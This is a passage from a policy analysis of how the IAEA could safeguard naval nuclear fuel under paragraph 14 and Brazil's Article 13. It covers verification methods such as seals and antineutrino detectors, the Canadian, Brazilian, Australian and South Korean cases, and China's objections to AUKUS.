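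Suppose 600 kg of uranium-235 enters the box, 588 kg leaves in casks and 10 kg becomes scrap. Inspectors would then have 2 kg left to explain, much as they would at a civil plant, without having seen the fuel. Philippe also suggests limiting the stockpile to two cores per reactor, one in the submarine and one in reserve, so that a government could not build up a large reserve by calling it naval fuel. He calls his overall model "mostly hypothetical".

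The scheme requires the state to disclose how much uranium-235 goes into a core. Philippe argues that this reveals only an upper limit on how long the core could last, not the submarine's tactical performance, and Shea thinks neither the amount nor the enrichment should be secret. Carlson, however, includes core loadings among the details the military exemption was meant to protect. If the navy keeps the amount secret, the IAEA can count casks but cannot verify that all the uranium is accounted for.

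### Tags, seals and checks in port

Once the fuel is aboard, the simplest check is whether anyone has opened the reactor, which seals can help show. Philippe would place seals on the hatch, beneath the outer deck. Rauf suggests several layers of seals on the reactor compartment, possibly including fibre-optic or electronic seals that record tampering. For Brazil's submarine, he suggests that inspectors check the seals during every port call longer than seven days, and at least quarterly while the submarine is in Brazilian waters. For Australia's sealed reactors, he tentatively suggests checks at least once a year. He puts question marks after many of these measures, including the seals on the Australian reactor compartments.

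A seal on one opening would not reveal a cut elsewhere in the hull, so inspectors would need to examine the hull too, at least after a long refit. They would also need to confirm that they were looking at the right submarine. Carlson points out that painted numbers are not enough, since a state could paint the same number on a different vessel.

Seals cannot show that there was fuel behind the hatch to begin with. Shea proposes two ways to show that a reactor is present and working. In the first, an inspector holds a neutron detector near the reactor and asks the commander to raise or lower the power. If the reading changes as expected, the reactor is running. Inspectors already use this method at research reactors, but a submarine would have to move away from nearby vessels so that their reactors did not affect the reading.

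The second method uses small tabs of a metal such as titanium or hafnium, which become radioactive when neutrons strike them. Inspectors would place the tabs in a sealed container beside the reactor, then later collect and analyse them for evidence that the reactor had produced substantial power. This would cover the months at sea, but inspectors would have to board the vessel and get close to one of its most secret parts.

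Shea would schedule the visits soon after the reactor first starts, after each refuelling, and one third and two thirds of the way through the core's life. For a 33-year core, that means gaps of about 11 years. Such visits could confirm that a naval programme was genuine, but they would be much too far apart to meet the IAEA's normal detection time of three months.

### Information barriers and neutrino detectors

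Inspectors can sometimes verify a fact about nuclear material without seeing classified details. They can use an information barrier, which is equipment or a procedure that takes a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed result, such as whether a sealed container holds more than a certain amount of uranium. Carlson cites the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on verifying bomb material whose shape, mass and composition were secret. He says it showed that such methods were workable, though it dealt with weapons material rather than submarine reactors.

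Rauf goes further and suggests that inspectors with security clearance might review the classified reactor design through an information barrier. That would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 14, which bars the IAEA's agreement from involving classified knowledge of the military activity. A radiation detector outside the hull seems more realistic.

Cogswell and Huber designed a way to check for a reactor in a submarine while it is in port, without anyone going aboard. A detector beneath the berth could pick up antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit and that pass through steel and water almost unhindered. Radioactive cerium and ruthenium left over from fission keep producing antineutrinos for many months after shutdown, so the check could work even when the reactor is off.

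In their calculation, a one-tonne detector 5 metres from the reactor would record at least 108 antineutrinos in two months after a fresh core's first patrol, against a background of 25 false counts. A detector of about 100 kg would be enough for a 90 per cent chance of noticing a missing reactor, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If a navy had eight submarines and inspectors checked each twice a year, there would be an average of 0.8 false alarms a year, so inspectors would need a way to repeat a measurement before accusing anyone.

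The signal could also reveal how much energy the reactor had produced, and therefore roughly how far the submarine had travelled. To prevent this, the navy could secretly vary the detector's distance from the reactor between 5 and 7.1 metres. The signal weakens with the square of the distance, so it is about half as strong at 7.1 metres as at 5, and a patrol could look the same as one that used half as much energy. Inspectors would still learn that a reactor was there.

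This protection becomes a weakness when two submarines are berthed side by side, because the neighbour's reactor can be mistaken for the missing one. In one arrangement that Cogswell and Huber modelled, the chance of detecting a missing core fell to 4 per cent. Detectors of one to two tonnes for each submarine would solve the problem, as would a separate berth where each submarine spent a few days alone. Checking whether the fuel was highly enriched or low-enriched would take a detector of around 10 tonnes.

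One experiment has detected antineutrinos from a reactor after shutdown, and another has run a movable detector at a power station for years. But nobody has measured the background under a submarine berth, and the method for reducing it still depends partly on an untested assumption. Even a perfect detector would not show how much uranium was in the core. It also could not check a new core before its first run, because the cerium and ruthenium would not yet exist.

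### Refuelling and return

Philippe's plan for refuelling begins in dry dock, with a closed workshop placed over the reactor hatch and connected to the fuel store. Inspectors check that the hatch seals are intact and then leave while workers open the reactor. The inspectors return to watch each spent fuel element move into a cask under water, then seal the casks. They also record the radiation pattern of a few casks for later inspectors to compare. Finally, someone lowers a detector into the reactor to confirm, without a visual check of the interior, that no spent fuel remains.

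The fuel is most vulnerable to diversion when the reactor is open and the inspectors are outside. If they counted the fuel elements at loading, a second count should reveal a missing one, unless someone had substituted a dummy. Measuring every cask rather than a random few would make substitution harder.

Counting fuel elements does not show how much uranium they still contain. In the 150-megawatt model, the highly enriched core starts with 522 kg of uranium-235 and ends with about 288 kg, which is more than eleven significant quantities. The reactor consumes the other 234 kg. If the IAEA's estimate of that consumption were wrong by 10 per cent, the error would be about 23 kg, nearly one significant quantity.

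The IAEA could reduce the error by measuring the spent fuel directly or by using metal tabs to estimate the total energy the reactor had produced. A navy might be more willing to disclose a lifetime total than the energy used on one patrol, since the total reveals little about where the submarine went. If the fuel went to a reprocessing plant, inspectors could measure the recovered uranium there. Otherwise, Philippe proposes keeping the fuel in sealed casks in a civil store under ordinary safeguards.

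A supplier may instead take back the submarine with its core still inside. Shea would have the buyer's account closed once the supplier reported removing the fuel, while Rauf would also have inspectors match the sealed reactor's identification marks to the original records. A match would show that the same reactor had returned, but the figures for the uranium inside would still be the supplier's own unless inspectors had measured it before the reactor was sealed or after the fuel was removed.

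## Canada's abandoned submarines and Brazil's special procedures

Canada was the first country to ask the IAEA about taking submarine fuel out of safeguards. It abandoned its submarine plans in 1989, before reaching any agreement with the IAEA, and the subject then lay dormant for about three decades. Brazil opened its own talks in December 2021 and is negotiating under Article 13 of its safeguards agreement. That article differs from paragraph 14 in several ways and does not describe a submarine reactor as a military use.

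### Canada's plan

In a June 1987 defence white paper, the Canadian government announced that it would buy ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines of British or French design that could patrol under the Arctic ice. Canada mined uranium but had no enrichment plant. As Rockwood describes the plan, Canada would send uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, to a nuclear-weapon state. That state would enrich the uranium, make the fuel and assemble it into a reactor for Canada. Any later reprocessing of the spent fuel would also be done in a nuclear-weapon state.

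Canada considered taking the uranium hexafluoride out of safeguards before export, while the Secretariat preferred to wait until the finished fuel had entered Canada's inventory. The timing affected what inspectors would be able to check, even though the enrichment would take place in another country either way.

Suppose Canada sent 100 tonnes of natural uranium abroad and got back 500 kg enriched to 93 per cent, which is almost 19 significant quantities. If Canada had withdrawn the uranium from safeguards before enrichment, inspectors could last have checked it as natural uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without enrichment. Canada would still have had to report the 500 kg, but only as a figure that inspectors could not check. Under the Secretariat's approach, the 500 kg would have entered Canada's safeguards accounts, which would at least have given the IAEA grounds to ask for a measurement.

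IAEA officials agreed to offer Canada both the approach they preferred and a weaker one in which the uranium would leave safeguards before export. They thought early withdrawal was inconsistent with the purpose of paragraph 14. They were prepared to propose it because Canada was also considering a direct transfer from one military to another without using paragraph 14, and the Director General disliked that idea more.

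This weakens the argument that keeping uranium under safeguards until there is an arrangement gives the IAEA the stronger position in such talks. The IAEA has that advantage only if the state needs the safeguarded uranium. A state whose ally is willing to supply a fuelled reactor can threaten to bypass the procedure, and the IAEA then has to decide how firmly to insist that the procedure also applies to imported fuel.

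The Canadian government cancelled the submarines in its April 1989 budget, mainly to save money, so the talks ended without either side refusing. They did not settle at what point material could be withdrawn from safeguards or whether a direct military transfer was legal, and the Board never had to decide whether to accept the weaker version.

Other countries showed occasional interest. Iran announced in 2012 that it would start building a nuclear submarine, and in 2016 its president reportedly ordered work on nuclear propulsion for ships. But when Rockwood wrote in 2017, no state had invoked paragraph 14 since the Canadian talks, and Brazil had not yet approached the IAEA about Article 13.

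### An agreement with four parties

In November 1990, Argentina and Brazil, both then outside the NPT, issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. They decided to set up a common system of accounting for nuclear material and to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They would then bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone, fully into force for both countries.

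In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) by treaty to run their common system, under which each country in effect inspects the other. The treaty committed both countries to use nuclear material and facilities exclusively for peaceful purposes. It also preserved their right to nuclear-powered submarines, "since propulsion is a peaceful application of nuclear energy".

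That December, the two states signed a safeguards agreement with ABACC and the IAEA. It is usually called the Quadripartite Agreement (INFCIRC/435), and it entered into force in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and both then confirmed with the IAEA that the existing agreement met the treaty's requirement for comprehensive safeguards. Brazil therefore negotiated its submarine clause several years before it joined the NPT.

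Brazil has a legal reason to call its attack submarine peaceful, because its constitution allows nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, as Brazil (2022) noted in a working paper for the NPT review conference. A clause with paragraph 14's heading, "non-peaceful activities", would have been awkward for a government that had to defend the submarine at home.

ABACC has its own rules for naval fuel. While the material is in use for propulsion, ABACC suspends its inspections, its access to operating records and the reports it normally receives. It still records the total quantity and composition of the material and any transfers out of the country. The suspended procedures resume when that use ends.

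### Article 13 and paragraph 14 compared

Article 13 follows the structure of paragraph 14 and shares much of its wording. The table lists the differences Rockwood identifies, along with the related change to Article 1 of the agreement.

| | INFCIRC/153 | Quadripartite Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic undertaking | Safeguards on material in all peaceful nuclear activities | Safeguards on material in all nuclear activities |
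| Title of the clause | Non-application of safeguards to material in non-peaceful activities | Special procedures |
| Uses covered | A nuclear activity that does not require safeguards, meaning a non-proscribed military one | Propulsion or operation of any vehicle, "including submarines and prototypes", or another non-proscribed activity agreed with the IAEA |
| First assurance | No conflict with a peaceful-use promise under IAEA safeguards | No conflict with earlier supply or item-specific agreements with the IAEA |
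| Second assurance | No nuclear explosives while safeguards do not apply | No nuclear explosives while the special procedures apply |
| Subjects of the arrangement | Timing, procedure, reporting, "etc." | Only such matters as timing, procedure and reporting |

Some of these differences are only a matter of tone. Argentina and Brazil had promised safeguards on everything, so they did not want to speak of withdrawing material. They reworded the first assurance to make clear that it did not cover peaceful-use promises in bilateral supply contracts. Rockwood considers the two versions similar in effect, and a promise to a foreign supplier would still bind Brazil under the contract.

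The omission of the word "peaceful" from Article 1 matters more. Without that word, Brazil can hardly argue that fuel passing from one navy to another never enters safeguards. If Brazil bought a fuelled reactor from France, the uranium would fall under the agreement whatever Brazil called the submarine, and only Article 13 could change how safeguards applied. Brazil therefore largely lacks the threat that helped Canada in the 1980s.

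It is less clear whether the term "special procedures" obliges Brazil to accept more checking than paragraph 14 would. The IAEA can argue that the term requires some actual measures, and that Brazil stays under safeguards throughout, replacing one set of measures with another. Brazil's working paper supports this argument, describing the procedures as "a customized set of practices and verification measures" that will let the IAEA conclude that no material was diverted.

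The opposing argument is that the list of subjects is shorter and lacks "etc.", so a future Brazilian government could claim that it owed the IAEA some dates and regular reports but no inspections. The words "such matters as" weaken that claim because they suggest the list is not complete. Like paragraph 14, Article 13 also bars the arrangement from involving classified knowledge. The text therefore allows verification without specifying how much, and Brazil's own description would make it embarrassing to offer only dates and reports.

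Article 13 is stricter than paragraph 14 on unusual military uses. If Brazil wanted special procedures for a military reactor unrelated to any vehicle, the IAEA would have to agree that the activity qualified. Under paragraph 14, the state may choose the activity itself, provided the NPT does not forbid it.

But Article 13 is looser on ships. Paragraph 14 covers only military activities, so the fuel of a nuclear-powered merchant ship stays under ordinary safeguards. Article 13 covers "any vehicle", which includes merchant ships, so Brazil could ask for special procedures for them too. This could matter in practice, because Brazil's naval secretary for nuclear safety and quality, Petronio Aguiar, also sees opportunities in commercial shipping, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Licença permite construção de casco de pressão do primeiro submarino* (2026), though he may not want to keep inspectors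 away from merchant ships.

### The talks since 2021

Brazil wrote to the IAEA on 10 December 2021, almost exactly thirty years after it signed the Quadripartite Agreement. It gave the two assurances that Article 13 requires and said that Brazilian plants, all under IAEA and ABACC safeguards, would make the fuel. The IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023), a report by the Director General to the Board, describes the letter and the first meetings.

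Brazil submitted a proposal for the special procedures on 25 May 2022, and talks began the next day with ABACC present. Brazil described in general terms how the submarine would operate, named the facilities involved and explained how it thought safeguards could apply. It also told the IAEA what it considered "classified and sensitive technology and information", so the talks started from Brazil's own definition of what was secret. The IAEA promised to protect classified knowledge.

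IAEA staff visited the facilities in October 2022. In November the IAEA answered with its own proposal for safeguards measures, designed to take account of the information Brazil wanted to protect. According to the 2023 report, these measures were meant to assure other states that the material was not diverted while the submarine or the prototype was using it. That aim is more ambitious than only reporting totals, as in paragraph 14.

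On 9 May 2023 the IAEA also wrote to ABACC to remind Brazil that it owed early design information on the planned facilities. The IAEA received preliminary information on 25 May, six days before the date of the Director General's report. Article 13 changes how nuclear material in certain uses is treated, but the talks did not relieve Brazil of its duty to declare new facilities.

Four more meetings had taken place by November 2024, when the Director General reported again in the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024). The talks had moved on to the prototype reactor and how to protect secret information about it and its fuel. In September 2024, Brazil supplied updated design information after requests from the IAEA and ABACC, and inspectors tested a special procedure for checking the building against its declared design without exposing sensitive parts.

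After press reports in March 2024 that France would keep helping Brazil with its nuclear-powered submarines, the IAEA also asked the French government for any information it was required to declare under its Additional Protocol. France replied that its cooperation, which began in 2008, concerned the submarines' conventional components, and that it would continue to report anything it was obliged to. Brazil has no Additional Protocol, so reports from its foreign partners are one of the few ways to check a programme like this from outside. But these reports cover less in Brazil's case than they would have in Canada's, because Brazil is developing the reactor and its fuel at home.

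According to Rauf's summary of the 2025 report, the two sides were by then discussing the equipment and techniques that inspectors might use on the fuel. This appears to be progress, since the earlier reports had dealt mostly with concepts, design information and secrecy. Japan's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025) acknowledged that the talks had accelerated. But Rauf complains that the IAEA has not released even generic details of the measures under discussion. Other governments know that the talks are about verifying the fuel, but they cannot judge whether the methods would work.

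In November 2026, almost five years after Brazil's letter, the talks were still under way, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. The delay has probably done the navy little harm so far, because the submarine is also late.

### The reactor on land

Brazil is building LABGENE, a land-based prototype of the submarine's propulsion plant, at Iperó in the state of São Paulo. Vasconcelos (2025), in *Um sonho ainda distante*, describes it as a full-scale model of the submarine's middle and rear sections, with the reactor in a section called block 40. According to slides by the Brazilian Navy (Marinha do Brasil), the prototype is meant to test systems and equipment and to serve as the reference for the plant that will go into the submarine.

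The navy once expected to commission the prototype in 2014, but workers were still assembling it in March 2026. That month Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who heads the navy's nuclear and technological development, told BBC News Brasil that delays and reduced funding had moved the submarine's completion date from 2024 to 2037 (*Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão*, Correio Braziliense, 2026). After the tests on land, the navy plans to build a second reactor and install it in the hull at Itaguaí, near Rio de Janeiro. In December 2026 Jornal do Comércio reported that a licence now allowed construction of the pressure hull.

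The prototype will need fuel years before the submarine does, so the safeguards question is more urgent than the 2037 date suggests. The prototype is also much easier to inspect, because it cannot go on patrol and inspectors could count its fuel and install seals and cameras as they do at a power station. Since inspectors could reach the reactor, only the need to protect its design can justify special procedures at Iperó.

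Even so, Article 13 expressly mentions prototypes, so Brazil does not have to argue that a reactor in a building counts as a vehicle. A state under paragraph 14 would have a harder time, because it would have to show that running a test reactor on land was itself a military activity. The mention of prototypes will probably be the first difference between the two clauses to matter in practice.

Brazil and the IAEA also have to decide when the special procedures start. The procedures may apply "only while" the material is in use for propulsion or in the operation of a submarine or prototype. The navy's slides show a separate fuel building at the LABGENE site. If storage is a peaceful activity, as the drafters of paragraph 14 agreed, fuel in that building should stay under ordinary safeguards until workers load it into the reactor. Brazil could argue that the fuel building is part of the prototype.

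There is a similar doubt about when standard safeguards would resume after the fuel leaves the submarine. In its working paper, Brazil plans to store the spent fuel in a pool and then transfer it to long-term dry storage, "whereupon" it will return to standard safeguards. On the most natural reading, they would resume only at the dry store. But the pool is storage too, and spent fuel often stays in a pool for years. If Brazil means that the special procedures should continue there, it is asking for more than the drafters of paragraph 14 would have allowed. The paper may just be loosely worded, and the arrangement could easily specify when standard safeguards resume.

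If the prototype is ready before the arrangement is, ordinary safeguards will apply to its fuel. The navy could then accept them until the arrangement is ready or leave the reactor unfueled. This gives the IAEA some bargaining power, more than it had with Canada, because Brazil has no foreign navy to supply the fuel instead.

The terms Brazil and the IAEA agree on for the prototype reactor at Iperó will probably shape those for the submarine. If inspectors measured the prototype's fuel before loading, with covers hiding its shape, the navy could hardly claim that measuring submarine fuel of the same design in the same way would reveal its secrets. Weak terms would also be hard to improve later, because Brazil could point out that the IAEA had already accepted them for a reactor that was easy to inspect.

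### Enrichment at home and no Additional Protocol

Brazil mines and enriches its own uranium and can make its own fuel. It has also declined to conclude an Additional Protocol. Both facts have drawn criticism, but they matter most in combination. The submarine will use low-enriched uranium, so a government that wanted to divert the fuel to weapons would want a secret plant to enrich it further. A country that builds its own centrifuges, as Brazil does, is better able to build such a plant, and the Additional Protocol helps inspectors find them.

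Japan told the Board in 2025 that a comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol was "the current verification standard" and encouraged all states to conclude both. According to Correio Braziliense, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo in 2024 that Brazil should submit to strict inspection. Rauf says that Brazil restricts inspectors' access to its centrifuges more than some other countries do, though the IAEA's annual reports record no failure to verify there.

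Visiting the navy's nuclear centre in August 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva argued that the submarine was important so that Brazil could enrich uranium for peaceful purposes and sell it to the world (RTP, *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos*). This is uncomfortably close to the justification for enrichment that Shea warned against. Brazil already has enrichment technology, but a naval programme could still justify a larger plant and stock of uranium.

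Brazil answers in its working paper that joining the Additional Protocol is a voluntary, sovereign decision, and that the right to use Article 13 does not depend on it. It also cites its record. Every year, the IAEA has found no indication that Brazil diverted declared material from peaceful activities. The navy's nuclear facilities are under safeguards and will remain so, and Brazil claims that they are the only military facilities in the world that are. Brazil and Argentina are inspected by both the IAEA and ABACC, and are among the countries inspected most often.

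Brazil is right about the law. Article 13 does not mention the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA could not refuse an arrangement merely because Brazil had not joined it. The navy's years of letting foreign inspectors into its own enrichment facilities also deserve some weight. No nuclear-weapon state has to do the same at its naval fuel plants.

The argument from two layers of inspection is weaker. A second inspectorate makes it harder to remove uranium from a declared plant unnoticed, especially since Argentina, which runs ABACC jointly with Brazil, would suffer from a Brazilian bomb. But both inspectorates check the same accounts, so they may both miss an undeclared plant. ABACC's rules also suspend its inspections of naval fuel while the fuel is in use, which is when the submarine raises the most doubt. In 2023 Brazil asked the IAEA General Conference for closer coordination between the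 two agencies to avoid "unnecessary duplication". That would save money, but the second check adds less as the agencies rely more on each other's work.

The navy mainly worries that inspections could expose sensitive details of its technology. The Additional Protocol allows managed access to protect such details, but Brazil may doubt that covering equipment and restricting inspectors' routes would be enough in a plant full of its own centrifuges. Brazil could also volunteer some wider access at naval sites as part of the Article 13 arrangement, without joining the protocol. The 2022 paper promises that inspectors can keep visiting the submarine programme's facilities, but it does not offer access to undeclared sites elsewhere in the country, where a secret enrichment plant would be.

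## Australia and South Korea: who must approve an arrangement

Australia and South Korea, unlike Brazil, have an Additional Protocol in force. Both need a foreign government to supply the uranium for their planned submarines, and each is negotiating with the IAEA Secretariat over an arrangement under Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement. China argues that the Secretariat may not settle what Article 14 means until the IAEA's member states reach a consensus. The Australian, British and American governments reply that the Secretariat can negotiate in confidence and then send the result to the Board of Governors "for appropriate action". That phrase does not specify whether the Board has to approve the arrangement.

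### Australia's sealed reactors

AUKUS is a partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Its main project is to replace Australia's six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. Anton Khlopkov, who directs a research centre in Moscow, described the expected deliveries at a workshop that China's mission in Vienna held in May 2024. According to his slides, which the IAEA circulated, the United States would supply three to five Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s. Australia would build the rest, to a British design with American technology, for delivery from the early 2040s.

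Australia will import complete, welded power units for the submarines it builds. These are reactors that arrive sealed with the fuel already inside. Australia has committed not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make reactor fuel for the programme. The easiest places to divert naval uranium are the enrichment plant and the fuel factory, and in this case both will be in countries that already have nuclear weapons.

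A trilateral agreement on naval propulsion, in force since January 2025, bars any transfer of the fuel until Australia has an Article 14 arrangement. Australia has thereby given up a threat that Canada could make in the 1980s, to accept a fuelled reactor from an ally without using paragraph 14. According to the IAEA's report of November 2024, Australia considers that Article 14, the other relevant provisions of its safeguards agreement and its Additional Protocol all apply to the programme. Australia must also notify the IAEA before a transfer and give the expected quantity and composition of the uranium.

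The Secretariat takes the same view of imported naval fuel in general. Ionut Suseanu, from its legal office, told the 2024 workshop that a comprehensive safeguards agreement has no mechanism for automatically excluding material. The agreement's reporting rules make no exception for naval fuel, so a state must report the import and then use Article 14 to take the material out of ordinary safeguards. Rockwood made the same argument more cautiously in 2017. The Secretariat's opinion does not bind other governments, but Australia's acceptance of the procedure will make it harder for the next buyer of a naval reactor to claim that the fuel never enters safeguards.

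### What inspectors have checked in Australia

Australia has no naval fuel yet, so inspectors have been examining sites and plans. In March 2023 Australia sent the IAEA preliminary design information on the facilities it intends to build. Two months later, inspectors visited the naval base where Australia will maintain the submarines and compared the planned construction site with the design information. They have since made complementary access visits, taken environmental samples and studied satellite images of the declared sites. Australia updated the design information in October 2024, when it chose the Henderson shipyard, near Perth, for major maintenance.

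The samples may be useful later because they show what the sites were like before any naval reactor arrived. But none of this tests a method for verifying the uranium in a sealed power unit. The more difficult subjects are still under negotiation, and the 2024 report lists several: what Australia must report in advance, what inspectors may verify before the fuel enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts, and when ordinary safeguards apply again. Australia accepts that inspectors need access to relevant locations before and during the arrangement, which is more than paragraph 14 expressly requires.

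In the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the AUKUS partners respond to the 2025 report and mention two further subjects. One is the boundary of the material balance area, which determines where a power unit enters and leaves the accounts. The other is "safeguards by design", which means planning a building so that inspectors can work in it later. The consultations were still going on in June 2026, according to the Mission's *Agenda item 11* (2026).

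American and British submarines will begin rotating regularly through the Australian naval base HMAS Stirling in 2027. Participants in China's 2024 workshop asked what safeguards would apply to maintenance on these submarines. The partners told the IAEA in advance about maintenance on an American submarine that arrived in October 2025, and said that Australians would do no nuclear or radiological work on it. Such visits transfer no fuel to Australia, so they do not test Article 14.

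### South Korea's home-made fuel

South Korea intends to do much more of the work itself. The government published its plan in May 2026. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines* (2026), the submarines will run on low-enriched uranium and go long intervals between refuellings, and the first will be launched in the mid-2030s. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's account of the Director General's first report on the programme, South Korea will design and make the reactors at home, and will make the fuel from imported uranium enriched to at most 20 per cent.

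| | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Weapon-grade | Enriched to at most 20 per cent |
| Reactor | Imported with the fuel sealed inside | Designed and made at home |
| Fuel fabrication | In the supplier countries | At home, from imported uranium |
| First submarine | Early 2030s, from the United States | Launch in the mid-2030s |
| Article 14 talks | Since 2023 | Since 2026 |

The United States approved the project in November 2025. In February, Rauf (2026) found no sign that South Korea had officially told the IAEA about its plans, and he argued that it was already obliged to. South Korea held a preliminary technical meeting with the IAEA on 16 June and formally notified it on 2 September that it wanted to start consultations, according to VOA's Korean service (2026). A few days later, Grossi told the Board that South Korea had provided the relevant declarations, according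 to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). They held the first technical consultation on 8 October. By November, the Director General had reported that South Korea "has implemented its reporting obligations", so in the IAEA's view Rauf's complaint no longer stands.

The same report said that the IAEA was "satisfied with the level of engagement". This refers to cooperation in the first months of talks and does not mean that the IAEA has found a way to verify the fuel. A South Korean official acknowledged that a later report might be less favourable. The Korea Herald's headline, *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* (2026), goes further than Grossi did. He said in June that there should be no concerns "insofar as you have a very solid agreement with the IAEA". No such agreement exists yet.

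South Korea's fuel is much less dangerous than Australia's, but South Korea will do more of the handling itself. Workers will process uranium in bulk at a fuel factory, where missing material would be harder for an inspector to notice than a missing sealed reactor. South Korea and the IAEA will therefore have to decide whether fuel fabrication already counts as a military activity, which paragraph 14 leaves open. Australia has no fuel factory, so its arrangement could come into force years earlier without settling that question.

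After the summit that led to the submarine plan, the United States also committed to supporting a process towards civil uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing in South Korea. The Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* warns that if South Korea enriched the submarine fuel itself, it could use the same technology to make weapon-grade uranium. South Korea currently plans to import the fuel, so an arrangement based on that plan should require new talks if the country later builds an enrichment plant.

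For now, South Korea's need to import fuel helps the IAEA. A senior South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that if the consultations went badly, Washington would not trust South Korea enough to provide nuclear material. He saw the IAEA arrangement as in effect a precondition for obtaining fuel. An American supplier that insists on an arrangement strengthens the IAEA's position, whereas the possibility of a foreign supplier weakened it in Canada's case. The IAEA keeps this advantage only as long as Washington cares more about the terms than about getting South Korea's submarines finished. At the end of November 2026, the two governments had still not settled who would supply the uranium.

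### China's objections

The IAEA's policy-making bodies had put AUKUS on their agendas seventeen times by April 2025, according to the concept note for a Chinese workshop that month, which the IAEA circulated. China objects that two nuclear-weapon states would transfer tonnes of weapon-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and that ordinary safeguards would not apply to it for years. It argues that no state has done anything like this before, so whatever Australia and the IAEA agree will become a model for others. It also argues that states have always developed the safeguards system by consensus, so the Secretariat and the three partners have no right to decide for everyone what Article 14 means.

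The first premise is broadly true. But the NPT does not prohibit transfers of highly enriched uranium, and Rockwood pointed out at the 2024 workshop that suppliers have regularly exported it as fuel for research reactors. This answers the claim that the transfer is unlawful. The exports are weaker evidence that the transfer is safe, because inspectors can visit a research reactor and count its fuel.

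Khlopkov cited an American case to show the danger. Between 1960 and 1968, up to 337 kg of highly enriched uranium went missing from the Apollo plant in Pennsylvania, which processed uranium for naval fuel among other work. He said investigators had found circumstantial evidence that it went to Israel's weapons programme. Australia will not have a processing plant, so the case is a better reason to watch the suppliers' factories, or the one South Korea plans to build, than to fear a sealed reactor in Australia.

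The second premise is also largely true. No nuclear-weapon state has transferred a naval reactor to a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, and no state has concluded an arrangement under Article 14. However, Canada negotiated with the Secretariat in the 1980s, as Australia is doing now, without waiting for a committee of member states to define the clause. Canada's example shows that a state can start talks this way, but not that the Secretariat can finish them alone.

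China's conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. Suseanu's own account partly supports that premise. He told the workshop that since 1959 member states have developed all the main safeguards documents through the Board or its committees, and that the Board has approved them. But those documents set general rules. After approving the model agreement in 1971, the Board authorised the Director General to negotiate agreements based on it, and it has authorised him to sign and implement them. The procedure in those agreements for settling questions of interpretation gives other member states no separate right to be consulted.

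Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese arms control scholar, anticipated this reply. Supporters of AUKUS compare an Article 14 arrangement to the subsidiary arrangements the Secretariat and a state routinely make to settle inspection details. Guo objected that subsidiary arrangements carry out measures the safeguards agreement already defines, while Article 14 defines hardly any. He is right. The Secretariat applies a rule governments wrote when it decides how often to inspect a reactor, but they gave it no rule for deciding whether a fuel factory is a military activity. It would have to settle that question itself, which is a good argument for involving the Board.

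It is a weaker argument for requiring a consensus of all member states, which would give each of them a veto. Xinhua reported that the Chinese ambassador, Li Song, told the Board in November 2023 that the three partners and the Secretariat may not interpret or decide on safeguards arrangements before member states agree. Guo goes further and wants the Secretariat to stop negotiating without authorisation, and the partners to stop their submarine cooperation, until members reach a solution. A state that opposed the submarines for military reasons could then block them by continuing to disagree about the safeguards. The NPT permits nuclear-powered submarines, and the drafters of paragraph 14 did not want the IAEA to have a veto over them.

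Committees at the IAEA also have a mixed record. Rockwood told the workshop that open-ended committees negotiated both INFCIRC/153 and the Additional Protocol, but that another, set up in 2005 to strengthen safeguards further, failed. She thought the result depended heavily on politics, and that in a tense period technical experts were better placed to solve new problems. Relations between China and the AUKUS partners would make a fourth committee difficult.

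The dispute over South Korea shows that, of these premises, the transfer of nuclear material matters most to China. At the Board on 18 November 2026, Li described American cooperation with South Korea as the second case, after AUKUS, of a transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes. He said that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors the fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Yet South Korea will not import weapon-grade uranium or a finished reactor. The summary of China's own 2024 workshop calls AUKUS "fundamentally different" from home-grown submarine programmes with low-enriched fuel. South Korea's programme is not entirely home-grown, since the uranium will come from abroad, but it is more like Brazil's than Australia's.

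Against South Korea, China therefore has to rely mainly on the claim that all members must agree on what Article 14 means. That claim should also apply to Brazil, whose Article 13 is worded differently but leaves similar gaps on secrecy, timing and verification. The Secretariat has negotiated with Brazil in the same way since 2021. China could consistently demand a general discussion of naval fuel that covered every programme. If it objects only to the submarines of American allies, its concern seems to be those submarines rather than what Article 14 means.

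### The AUKUS partners' reply

The United Kingdom spoke for the three AUKUS partners at the Board in September 2026 (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). The partners argue that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty permits transfers of nuclear material at any level of enrichment, as long as they are not for nuclear weapons and comply with the relevant safeguards obligations. They also say that the IAEA may negotiate with a state directly and in confidence, and they call suggestions that the Board will be bypassed "categorically false".

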